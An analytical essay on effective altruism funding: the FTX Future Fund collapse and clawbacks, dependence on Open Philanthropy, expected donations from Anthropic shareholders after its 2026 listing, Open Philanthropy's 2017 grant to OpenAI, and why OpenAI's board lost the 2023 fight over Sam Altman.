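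Other members saw different dangers. One April post warned that free spending would look bad and cloud members' judgement. Ben Kuhn argued in May that grift (taking the money under false pretences) was a bigger risk than either. MacAskill was more favourable to spending in "EA and the current funding situation", published the same month. In 2025, a commenter recalled him accepting that the movement might be spending badly and that its old frugality had merits, but also arguing that spending too little could be a mistake, since doing more good usually takes more resources. The commenter still liked the essay, but thought it left out whether the money had been acquired ethically and how much harm it would do the movement if it hadn't.

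That omission was typical. Judging by their titles, all seven posts were about how money affects the people who receive it, not where it came from. The movement's most celebrated donor was stealing from his customers at the time, but members were on guard against dishonest applicants.

The old worries also remained after the money disappeared. jenn quotes the blogger Ozy, who complained in early 2024 that parts of the movement still confused doing good with travelling, having adventures and spending time with famous people.

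### What the Future Fund gave, and what its grantees could keep

Published totals for the Future Fund's grants differ by as much as a factor of two. The EA Forum's page on the fund gives around $100 million, while a commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* put the awards at roughly $150 million to $200 million. Both may be right if the lower figure includes only money paid and the higher one includes money promised. Beckstead and colleagues warned when they resigned that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. Different cut-off dates could also explain part of the gap. Either total is far less than the $1 billion the fund had said it might spend in 2022.

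The community's own share was smaller still. Someone replying to that commenter noted that several of the larger recipients were bioscience firms and other bodies with no clear connection to EA. But organisations connected with MacAskill received about $33 million, between a sixth and a third of everything the fund gave, depending on which total is right.

Grantees then had to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate can demand the return of payments made before the bankruptcy to repay the people the company owes. A charity has a weaker defence than a supplier that delivered goods, because it gave the donor nothing of comparable value and the money may have belonged to defrauded customers. Some organisations returned their grants voluntarily, including BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk. Effective Ventures (EV) repaid money as part of a settlement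 with the estate.

In 2025 one commenter suggested that grantees would have done better to listen to Phil Trammell, who argues that philanthropists should often invest their money and spend it much later. Grantees would then have saved much of the FTX money, but another commenter pointed out that unspent money was the easiest for the estate to recover. A reserve protects a charity against the loss of a donor only if the money came from someone else. Donors may also object to a charity that hoards their gifts, since they could have invested the money themselves. A defender of long-term investment agreed that a charity would betray its donors if it raised money for this year's work and secretly planned to keep it for decades.

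Habryka distrusted Bankman-Fried, but Habryka's organization, Lightcone, still took a grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation. The field had so few large funders that money refused from one was hard to replace.

### One dominant funder again

The collapse immediately made the community more dependent on its largest remaining funder. The newsletter *EA updates for April 2022* estimated that $100 million a year would put the Future Fund at about Open Philanthropy's level. As a rough illustration, if each gave that amount to AI safety and other long-term causes, and all other donors together gave $50 million, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 40 percent (100 ÷ 250). Without the Future Fund, it would have risen to 67 percent (100 ÷ 150). If the other donors gave only $20 million, the share would have risen from 45 to 83 percent.

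The contribution of the other donors is an assumption, and AI safety's own figures may have differed from those for long-term causes in general. But whatever the other donors gave, when one of two similar funders disappears, the remaining one's share has to rise unless somebody replaces the missing money.

Nobody had fully replaced FTX's funding by October 2025. That month Open Philanthropy published a post called "AI safety and security need more funders", which admitted that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and invited others to correct its blind spots. The quotation comes from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a report in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The admission fits the higher percentages above better than the lower ones. If Open Philanthropy didn't cut its grants, the other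 donors in the example would have to triple their giving, from $50 million to $150 million, to bring its share back from 67 to 40 percent.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving the next month, partly to show that it no longer gave away only Moskovitz and Tuna's money. It reorganised its work into funds for separate causes and invited anyone giving more than $250,000 a year to join them. It told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from other donors within a few years. That is a real change, but the money was for global health and wellbeing, where "Doing EA Better" and other critiques had found less of a problem than in AI safety.

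Pooled funds also add more donors than decision-makers. If twenty donors join a fund and let its staff choose the grants, charities still have to satisfy a single group. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer AI safety donors similar services, so new donors can choose whose judgment to rely on. But as Transformer observed, Coefficient's call for fresh opinions will achieve little if the new donors leave their decisions to Coefficient.

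Fundraisers say that attitudes have changed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Charities now want more funders, and the Centre for Effective Altruism made varied funding a goal. Finding those funders is harder, because adopting a policy does not produce another donor as rich as Moskovitz. Most people now expect the next rich donors to AI safety to come from Anthropic.

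### Preparing for Anthropic's money

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that ordinary donors should give sooner. Jeff Kaufman works on detecting new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio and usually gives away half his income. Many early Anthropic employees were sympathetic to EA and there was talk of the company listing on the stock market, so he thought his favourite charities might soon be short of staff and plans rather than money. He considered using some of his savings to help them grow before then.

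Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a supporter has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. If he gives half each year, it gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9 percent to this year's budget or only 1 percent to next year's. Kaufman explained in the comments that his main point was about smooth funding, since a charity can use money better when its budget doesn't suddenly grow tenfold.

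The argument is sound if the $10 million arrives, but otherwise the supporter has spent his savings helping a charity expand just before it most needs him. One commenter thought the community had made a similar mistake with FTX. He wrote that charities had been wrong to treat FTX's money as certain even if Bankman-Fried was honest, because massive fraud was a freak event but young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail. Another commenter expected many employees to become more selfish as they grew richer and to find reasons to keep what they had meant to give away. He knew of few people under 40 who had donated millions after a windfall.

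Some people thought the discussion was premature. Under jenn's post, a sceptic argued that a careful Anthropic billionaire would pick charities directly or hire a private staff, rather than give indiscriminately to a movement as Bankman-Fried had. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn had all kept control of their own giving. The sceptic added that a large influx of money would be a good problem to have, and people could deal with it if it happened. Organisations that had to repay FTX money might disagree, since a grant may already be spent by the time a problem with the donor is obvious.

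In *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026), Sam Anschell, who worked at Coefficient Giving but wrote in a personal capacity, advised members to start or join organisations because money would soon be less scarce than people who could use it. He expected earning to give to matter less, since if funding for a cause doubles, the next grant may do only half as much good per dollar. He also urged charities to spend more on compliance, conflict-of-interest rules and checks on job applicants' past conduct, and to ask how each decision would look in the New York Times. Members had called for much of this after FTX collapsed, and Anschell wanted it in place before the new money arrived.

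Expectations for funding kept rising. A later post, *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA*, made no confident forecast, but its author would be more surprised if EA funding in 2028 were less than twice its 2025 level than if it were more than eight times that level.

By May 2026, the mood was beginning to worry people who remembered 2022. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026), Abraham Rowe recalled that six months before FTX collapsed, he had drafted a post criticising the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a candidate whom many effective altruists supported. He regretted never publishing it, and he was now having the same feelings again. He heard about Anthropic's money every day. People offered him jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit to the world, and told him that moving to San Francisco would make him 10 to 1,000 times as influential.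 He was about to start a small charity, and felt that the community saw this as a mistake.

Rowe called Anthropic "a legitimate company" and did not accuse it of being another FTX. He said many of its staff were thoughtful and generous, and he expected the new funding to be good on the whole. But he worried about what the money would do to people like him. The EA he had joined demanded sacrifices, and he distrusted the coincidence that the best thing he could do for the world might also be comfortable, well paid and close to power.

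Several replies defended the money. David Denkenberger pointed out that the Future Fund had supported only long-term causes, so global poverty and animal welfare still needed funds throughout the boom. He also mentioned uses for money that require hardly any effective altruists, such as cash for poor families or stockpiles of protective equipment, and cited an estimate that good projects could absorb about $1 trillion. KSL reported that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has since been building a supply chain for phones so that it can grow quickly. Another commenter told Rowe that people might disagree with him about what does the most good, and that he would do better to argue about particular projects than about the atmosphere.

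That advice is partly fair, since a change in atmosphere doesn't show that any particular grant is bad. But Rowe complained that money and status distort how people judge projects, and having the same people examine the projects one by one won't settle whether their judgment is distorted.

### What has arrived so far

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold $81.3 billion of shares, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used a year earlier. One commenter on his post had given a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would never list.

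*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), published in Fortune, described Anthropic's charitable plans. The largest is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns and to which it contributed 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion. Including the fund, the total was $156 billion at a share price of about $95.

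Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing with the regulator describes these promises as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

All this wealth is in one company's shares, so its value changes daily. The table applies TechCrunch's method to five share prices from the first two weeks and leaves out the founders' pledges.

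| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Value of the fund, staff pledges and match |
|---|---|---|
| 18th, offer price | $83.00 | $136 billion |
| 19th, early trading | about $95 | $156 billion |
| 23rd, close | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| 25th, lowest price | $73.85 | $121 billion |
| 30th, close | $106.45 | $175 billion |

The low comes from finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) and the last price from *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report. In the five days between them, the charitable total rose by more than $50 billion on paper. A commenter on Kaufman's post had estimated all EA-related funding at about $900 million a year, so the increase equaled nearly sixty years of funding at that rate.

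Very little of this has reached a charity. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November. Some shares are already in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, but these funds have no deadline for paying out. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will start distributing money.

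Anthropic has made some gifts from other sources. It promised $50 million to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local charities. It has also committed $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. Canelakes counts a further $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, as political spending. None of these commitments gives a windfall to the organisations that had been preparing for one since December 2025, though a few employees may have given privately after a share sale in February.

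The amount that will eventually go to EA causes is also uncertain. According to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, which cites the Financial Times, more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so most of the staff who have promised shares have probably not taken the pledge. Those who have may still hold much of the wealth if many of them joined early.

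### Is this 2022 again?

Writers who compare Anthropic's donors with Bankman-Fried have at least four dangers in mind, and FTX is better evidence for some than for others.

FTX's collapse is good evidence of what happens when funding suddenly disappears. Its grantees lost instalments they were counting on, and some had to repay money they had already received. Such repayments are unlikely to happen again. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from shares they earned honestly. But future gifts could certainly vanish. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its founders may change their minds. A charity that hires staff now because it expects to receive shares in 2027 is making the same mistake as the EV projects that spent money FTX had promised before they received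 it.

The new donors could even leave the community more exposed to a single failure. At $95 a share, employees' pledges and the company's match come to $76 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that a year would provide $3.8 billion. If only a quarter of this went to EA causes, they would receive $950 million a year, slightly more than all existing funding of about $900 million. About half of the movement's income would then depend on Anthropic, no matter how many individuals gave. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares before they give, or by having their donor-advised funds sell them at once. The $53 billion match would also need to be sold.

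Bankman-Fried's fortune was also connected to Anthropic, in which he invested early through FTX and Alameda. Moskovitz was an early investor too.

The comparison is much weaker for grift, because FTX's collapse exposed a dishonest donor but didn't show how many applicants had been faking. The evidence is still members' own observations. James Özden, who works in philanthropy, replied to Rowe that he was seeing more people and organisations pretend to care about EA to get funding. He quoted an old comment by Benjamin Todd, who had explained that members used to treat frugality as a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, but that this stopped working once good salaries were normal. This plausibly explains how grift becomes easier, but it doesn't show how common grift is. Denkenberger's experience, by contrast, suggests that paid EA work is hard to get. He reckoned that EA jobs attract between 30 and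 300 applicants each and that thousands of well-qualified people have failed to get one.

If grift is a problem, the remedy is the same whoever the donor is. A commenter on jenn's post proposed that applicants show some original work on the problem they want to address, such as a detailed analysis or a small project, before receiving money. Such work would be harder to fake than enthusiasm, but requiring it would exclude people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

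Reputational harm is the danger people most readily associate with FTX, but Anthropic's case is only partly similar. Bankman-Fried embarrassed his grantees because he had committed a crime, and nobody in these discussions accuses Anthropic of fraud. The reputational risk of taking Anthropic's money depends instead on a disagreement about AI that a court cannot settle. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who regards the company's work as a threat to everyone's life, told Rowe's readers that it was far worse than FTX, but readers who think Anthropic makes AI safer will not be embarrassed by its money.

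Commenters on Rowe's post also disagreed about why the community had political enemies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suspected that the community had created many of them by pursuing influence so intensely. Others replied that an industry facing regulation would have opposed the community anyway, and that the pursuit of influence had only made effective altruists an easier target. FTX is poor evidence on this question too, because the fraud did so much damage that the effect of Bankman-Fried's heavy political spending is difficult to isolate.

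The remaining danger is that recipients will hesitate to criticise the company that made their donors rich. People showed a similar hesitation in 2022. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* who had spoken to Bankman-Fried admitted that even after the crash he had been reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried, in case Bankman-Fried became powerful again. Habryka had also found people afraid to repeat what they knew.

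Many of the AI safety groups that succeeded the Future Fund's grantees are supposed to be studying Anthropic, whereas those grantees were not supposed to be studying FTX. Some test Anthropic's models, some advise governments on how to regulate it, and others campaign to stop the kind of development it does. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, wrote on LessWrong that its employees could be a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. A better comparison than FTX would be an accountant who depends on gifts from the staff of the firm he audits. He might be honest, but readers of his report would still want to know about the gifts.

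Another commenter on jenn's post described this danger in the most detail and thought it more serious than students feigning interest in EA to get free trips. Donors with AI shares have a reason to dislike campaigns for a pause in AI development. Even if these donors threatened no one, grantmakers might quietly stop recommending such campaigns, and members might stop writing in favour of them. The commenter suggested that organisations disclose how much they receive from people with large stakes in AI companies and limit it to a fixed share of their budget. The most sensitive organisations would refuse major gifts from such people, and other donors would give them longer grants so that they could afford to refuse.

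Commenters on Rowe's post disagreed about how often money changes people's minds in this way. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained that forum members dismiss conflicts of interest and tell critics to address the argument instead. He thought readers should give somewhat less weight to anyone with a large financial interest in the answer. West replied that he knew few examples of people whom AI money had corrupted, and that most of those he could think of had held unusual views or wanted to make a profit from the start. calebp objected that clever people who had been corrupted would also have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so West's standard of evidence might miss most cases. West agreed, but thought this was no reason to start by assuming corruption.

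A few organisations have rules about whose donations they accept, which avoids having to decide whether anyone is corrupt. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It had also turned down donations that these rules allow. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes nothing from the companies that build the most advanced AI or from their employees. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from such employees, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepted money from the companies themselves.

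An organisation that refuses Anthropic's money depends more on other donors, above all Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their own Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from them. That has not satisfied Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She says Coefficient refused to fund her organisation because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since grantmakers reject applicants for many reasons. But a campaign has few other large donors to ask if Coefficient rejects it and Anthropic's employees have a financial reason to avoid it.

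## Was Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI a mistake?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. After the board's defeat in November 2023, some members of the community called the grant a blunder that should end careers. Karnofsky and Moskovitz have defended it, and earlier in 2023 one forum member had called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made.

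### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the grant in March 2017. OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing this larger grant. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research.

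Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and governments that employed some of the best researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. That forecast was good, but its description of OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" looks worse, since a former Open Philanthropy employee later voted to dismiss the most prominent of them.

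The grant announcement does not discuss whether $30 million might speed up the technology whose dangers worried Open Philanthropy, as a forum member pointed out in 2023. Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely because of its technical advisers' views, but it didn't say which advisers. If they included Amodei and Christiano, OpenAI's own employees had helped to assess OpenAI, and the disclosure let readers discount their assessment without giving them an independent one.

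### The missing review and the seat

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year grant, when it would consider renewing it. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks.

Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the thorough review. A forum member who searched for it found nothing, and the people who replied couldn't point to one either. The member also found no later grant to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database and guessed that the verdict had been unfavourable. A more mundane explanation for the lack of later grants is that by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit company with investors and no longer needed charity. Open Philanthropy had promised to carry out the review but not to publish it, so one may exist in private. The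 lack of a public review matters because one written in 2020 would have judged the grant without hindsight about the events of 2023.

Karnofsky kept his board seat a little longer than the grant lasted. Tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list him as an unpaid director every year from 2017 to 2021. He left because of a potential conflict of interest, as Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, and many people regard her as his successor. One commentator speculated that Karnofsky had recommended her, but the grant announcement mentions no right to name a replacement. Toner lost her seat when Altman returned.

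### The charge against the grant

Stephen Fowler made the harshest case against the grant in a 2024 LessWrong post. He argued that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this because people rarely turn down great wealth and power. He also argued that decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no reason to make better ones, and concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should have any part in future AI safety decisions.

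The first reply pointed out that Open Philanthropy had bought influence over OpenAI and hadn't aimed to speed it up. Fowler accepted this but still thought the grant was bad, because the board had been unable to remove Altman and the connection to Open Philanthropy had let OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there. He also thought the money could have done more elsewhere. By his rough estimate, $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or four years at its 2020 budget.

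Fowler claimed that the grant was obviously bad at the time, which is much harder to show than that it turned out badly. An opponent noted that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave him a real chance of not returning. If the outcome was uncertain even then, Karnofsky could hardly have known it six years earlier. Fowler said this argument changed his view only slightly, because Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the average bettor did.

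Another commenter suggested looking for people who had objected at the time. One participant said he had argued publicly against the inside strategy since 2018, predicting that commercial incentives and conflicts of interest would ruin it. That was after the grant but well before the failure, so at least one person saw the danger without hindsight.

### What difference did $30 million make?

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, went back through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before answering the critics on the EA Forum. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and created its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019, or its other early funders might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed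 AI down by taking part.

OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy made the grant in March 2017, so it probably would have survived as a start-up without the money. It is harder to say whether it would have reached 2019 in equally good condition. The nonprofit's finances come from its filings on ProPublica, and the last two columns of the table assume that Open Philanthropy paid the grant in equal yearly instalments.

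| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of income | As a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | 30% | 35% |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | 20% | 19% |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million | 31% | Three times the total |

The grant was therefore a large part of the budget. The first instalment alone exceeded OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing, which Fowler quoted as $7.9 million. The low spending in 2019 is misleading because the work moved to the new company, whose costs the nonprofit's filing leaves out.

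Without the first two instalments of the grant, and with nothing else changed, OpenAI would have ended 2018 $17.8 million in the red instead of $2.2 million in the black. It was spending about $4.3 million a month that year, so the shortfall equals roughly four months of spending. OpenAI would have had to find new money by about the end of August or spend less.

The gap may have been larger. According to OpenAI's *SCHEDULE O*, a supplement to its 2018 filing, an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. That equals Open Philanthropy's second and third instalments combined, though another donor could have given the same sum. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, the whole grant had arrived by the end of 2018, and without the grant OpenAI would have been short by $27.8 million, or six and a half months of spending. If the last instalment instead came in 2019, as planned,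 it can't have paid for much research that year, because the nonprofit spent little and ended the year with $30.8 million.

The grant also did not turn into an investment in the company, a possibility one forum member had raised. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) reported that the nonprofit had kept all its financial assets when it created the business. But the company benefited from research that the grant had helped pay for.

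OpenAI had recently survived the loss of a bigger donor, which suggests that it could have replaced $18 million to $28 million in the middle of 2018. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that, during talks about the organisation's future, Musk had stopped giving $5 million a quarter. That is $20 million a year, twice what Open Philanthropy gave a year. OpenAI (2024) dates the talks to late 2017 and says that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld the money. Both accounts come from OpenAI's side of the dispute, but they support Moskovitz's claim that other donors would have helped.

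They don't prove it, because Hoffman had to replace only one donor. If Open Philanthropy had never given anything, OpenAI would have needed to replace a total of $30 million a year, more than it spent in 2017. The original funders' promise of up to $1 billion, which Moskovitz also mentioned, was worth little. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else, which puts Open Philanthropy's share at roughly a fifth of the total.

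By early 2017, however, OpenAI's leaders already believed they would need billions of dollars a year, and by the end of that year they were planning a for-profit company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts Microsoft's investment between 2019 and 2023 at $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant. The grant changed OpenAI's path only if, without it, other donors would have refused to fill the gap in 2018, OpenAI could not have started its company a few months earlier, and the research it would have given up was what persuaded investors.

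A forum commenter defended that last possibility by comparing research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. With 100 draws, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and 30 more draws raise it to 73 percent. On these invented odds, the grant would have added ten percentage points to OpenAI's chances, unless someone else would have replaced the money. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. On the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, he had seen investors respond to a good story and smaller milestones. A less impressive OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms, but it would probably still have raised money.

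If Open Philanthropy had refused the grant, then, OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors a few months to half a year earlier. This could have slowed OpenAI down, because it would have had less to show them, or sped it up, because commercial money would have arrived sooner. The figures are not precise enough to determine which.

The implied endorsement could have mattered more than the money. The forum member who praised the grant so highly also guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. Nobody has a good estimate of the grant's share of that effect. If it was 1 percent, the grant brought powerful AI forward by about two to eleven days, and if it was 20 percent, by about one to seven months.

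### What was the board seat worth?

Even if the money had no effect, Open Philanthropy may have wasted it. The partnership was supposed to justify the cost, so the grant's defenders need to show what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

Before the board crisis, Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had allowed Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance during its early years. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous AI, but thought OpenAI had set important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. The transcript quoted on the EA Forum is garbled where he gives his verdict, and one reader took him to be very uncertain. His contrast between better and worse grants makes most sense if he meant that this was one of the better ones.

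He did not name any decision that OpenAI had made differently because of him. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them, but that legal limits might prevent him from saying more. Another forum member recalled Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioning positive changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Directors normally keep board discussions private, so the lack of examples isn't suspicious in itself, but it leaves the public relying on the word of people who made the grant or worked for Open Philanthropy.

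Some defenders pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. A critic replied that the computing power used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would be about 311 times as large after four years, and the promised amount would be less than 0.1 percent of it. Karnofsky had also left the board about two years earlier, so it is hard to credit him with the promise.

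Critics pointed to an exchange in 2022, when someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. He answered that he didn't know and hadn't signed one. A commenter in Fowler's thread thought Karnofsky should have asked his contacts in the company or Toner, who was then on the board. He had no formal duty to investigate by then, but one might have expected a funder that had paid for a role in OpenAI's governance to take an interest.

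One critic argued that OpenAI wouldn't have given up a valuable board seat unless it badly needed the money. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to major backers, and that Altman had treated this one more like a friendly invitation than a sale. This reply weakens the claim that the money was crucial, but also suggests that Altman didn't expect the seat to constrain him much.

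The board seat's voting power changed a good deal. The 2017 filing on ProPublica lists five directors, including Karnofsky, Altman and Musk. The board later grew to about nine, then shrank to six by the autumn of 2023, when four votes made a majority. Toner cast one of those four votes. Open Philanthropy could not have planned this in 2017, because it depended on other directors leaving.

On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, a forum member still considered the grant a good bet, but worried that he might return and remove the safety-minded directors. Both happened three days later. Another commenter thought that buying the seat had been reasonable and that the mistake was failing to protect it. People concerned with AI safety held about half the board seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later. The seat brought real legal power, but the episode suggests that Open Philanthropy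 overestimated what a board could do against a chief executive whose employees would follow him elsewhere.

### Scapegoating or accountability?

Fowler's demand that those responsible lose their influence caused as much argument as the grant. One commenter called the demand scapegoating and quoted Google's advice on "blameless" reviews, an idea borrowed from aviation and medicine. According to that advice, people who fear punishment hide what they know, so investigators should assume that everyone meant well and look for the cause of the failure. The commenter also warned that a community that replaces its leaders after every mistake will always have inexperienced ones.

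A critic answered that blameless reviews work inside an organisation because its managers can order an investigation and change people's jobs. Nobody had that power over Karnofsky, and much of the AI safety field depended on Open Philanthropy's grants. Outsiders could only say publicly that they trusted his judgement less, which the critic did not consider scapegoating.

Other commenters worried that grantmakers would learn to choose safe projects if they lost their positions when a risky grant visibly failed, but nobody noticed the good opportunities they passed up. One commenter suggested distinguishing a grant that only wasted money from one that clearly risked serious harm from the start. Another would judge leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed, and would more readily forgive someone who said a decision was difficult and listened to objections than someone who used influence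 to silence critics.

These standards are fairer than Fowler's, but applying them requires evidence about what Open Philanthropy knew and whom it listened to. Both sides said they would welcome an investigation or something close to one, and Fowler's main opponent also suggested a public apology. The review planned for 2020 could have supplied much of this evidence. Without that evidence, people still disagree about whether the grant was a reasonable gamble.

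The demand to exclude the people responsible failed. Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could still reduce that risk significantly. Open Philanthropy had similarly hoped to gain influence over OpenAI through its $30 million grant in 2017.

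## Why did OpenAI's board lose, and what did the community conclude?

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, as the law firm WilmerHale later found in its review, but that authority was of little use once nearly everyone who worked for him threatened to leave with him. Forum members argued about whether more capable directors could have won, whether effective altruism (EA) had been behind the dismissal, and whether the dismissal had anything to do with the dangers of AI. Most of the people who knew the answers said nothing for months, and some did not explain their actions until they testified under oath.

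### Power on paper

The directors could appoint anyone to run the company, but they couldn't make 700 employees work for that person, and those employees had a great deal of money at stake. In the comments under Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), the pseudonymous writer gwern noted that OpenAI's founders had wanted directors without shares, so that profit wouldn't influence them. When they designed this structure in 2018 and 2019, nobody expected the company to be worth more than $90 billion a few years later, or worried about how stakes of that size would affect the staff. Even if employees held only a tenth of the company, their average stake was about $13 million. They were also waiting for a planned sale that would let them cash out some of their holdings.

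The employees probably had motives besides money. Altman had interviewed everyone OpenAI hired, according to gwern, and many of them were loyal to him. An EA Forum member who talked to a couple of employees was convinced that they were sincerely frustrated at not knowing why the board had fired him.

Microsoft's job offer made it easy for OpenAI's staff to leave, since Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to most of its technology. One forum member guessed that the staff's letter was largely a bluff, because people who had chosen OpenAI didn't want to work for Microsoft. It may have been, but the directors would have taken an enormous risk by calling it. If the staff had left, the nonprofit's charter would have applied to almost nobody, and the same researchers would have built the same systems at Microsoft without being bound by it.

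Microsoft's offer also undermined the directors' last threat, which was to let OpenAI collapse. In October 2025 testimony, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Employees quoted the remark against the board in their letter, but a LessWrong commenter admired it, comparing OpenAI to a damaged cell that destroys itself before it can turn cancerous. Toner's position is reasonable for a charity whose purpose is to keep a technology safe, but with Microsoft's offer open, the same work could have continued there after OpenAI collapsed.

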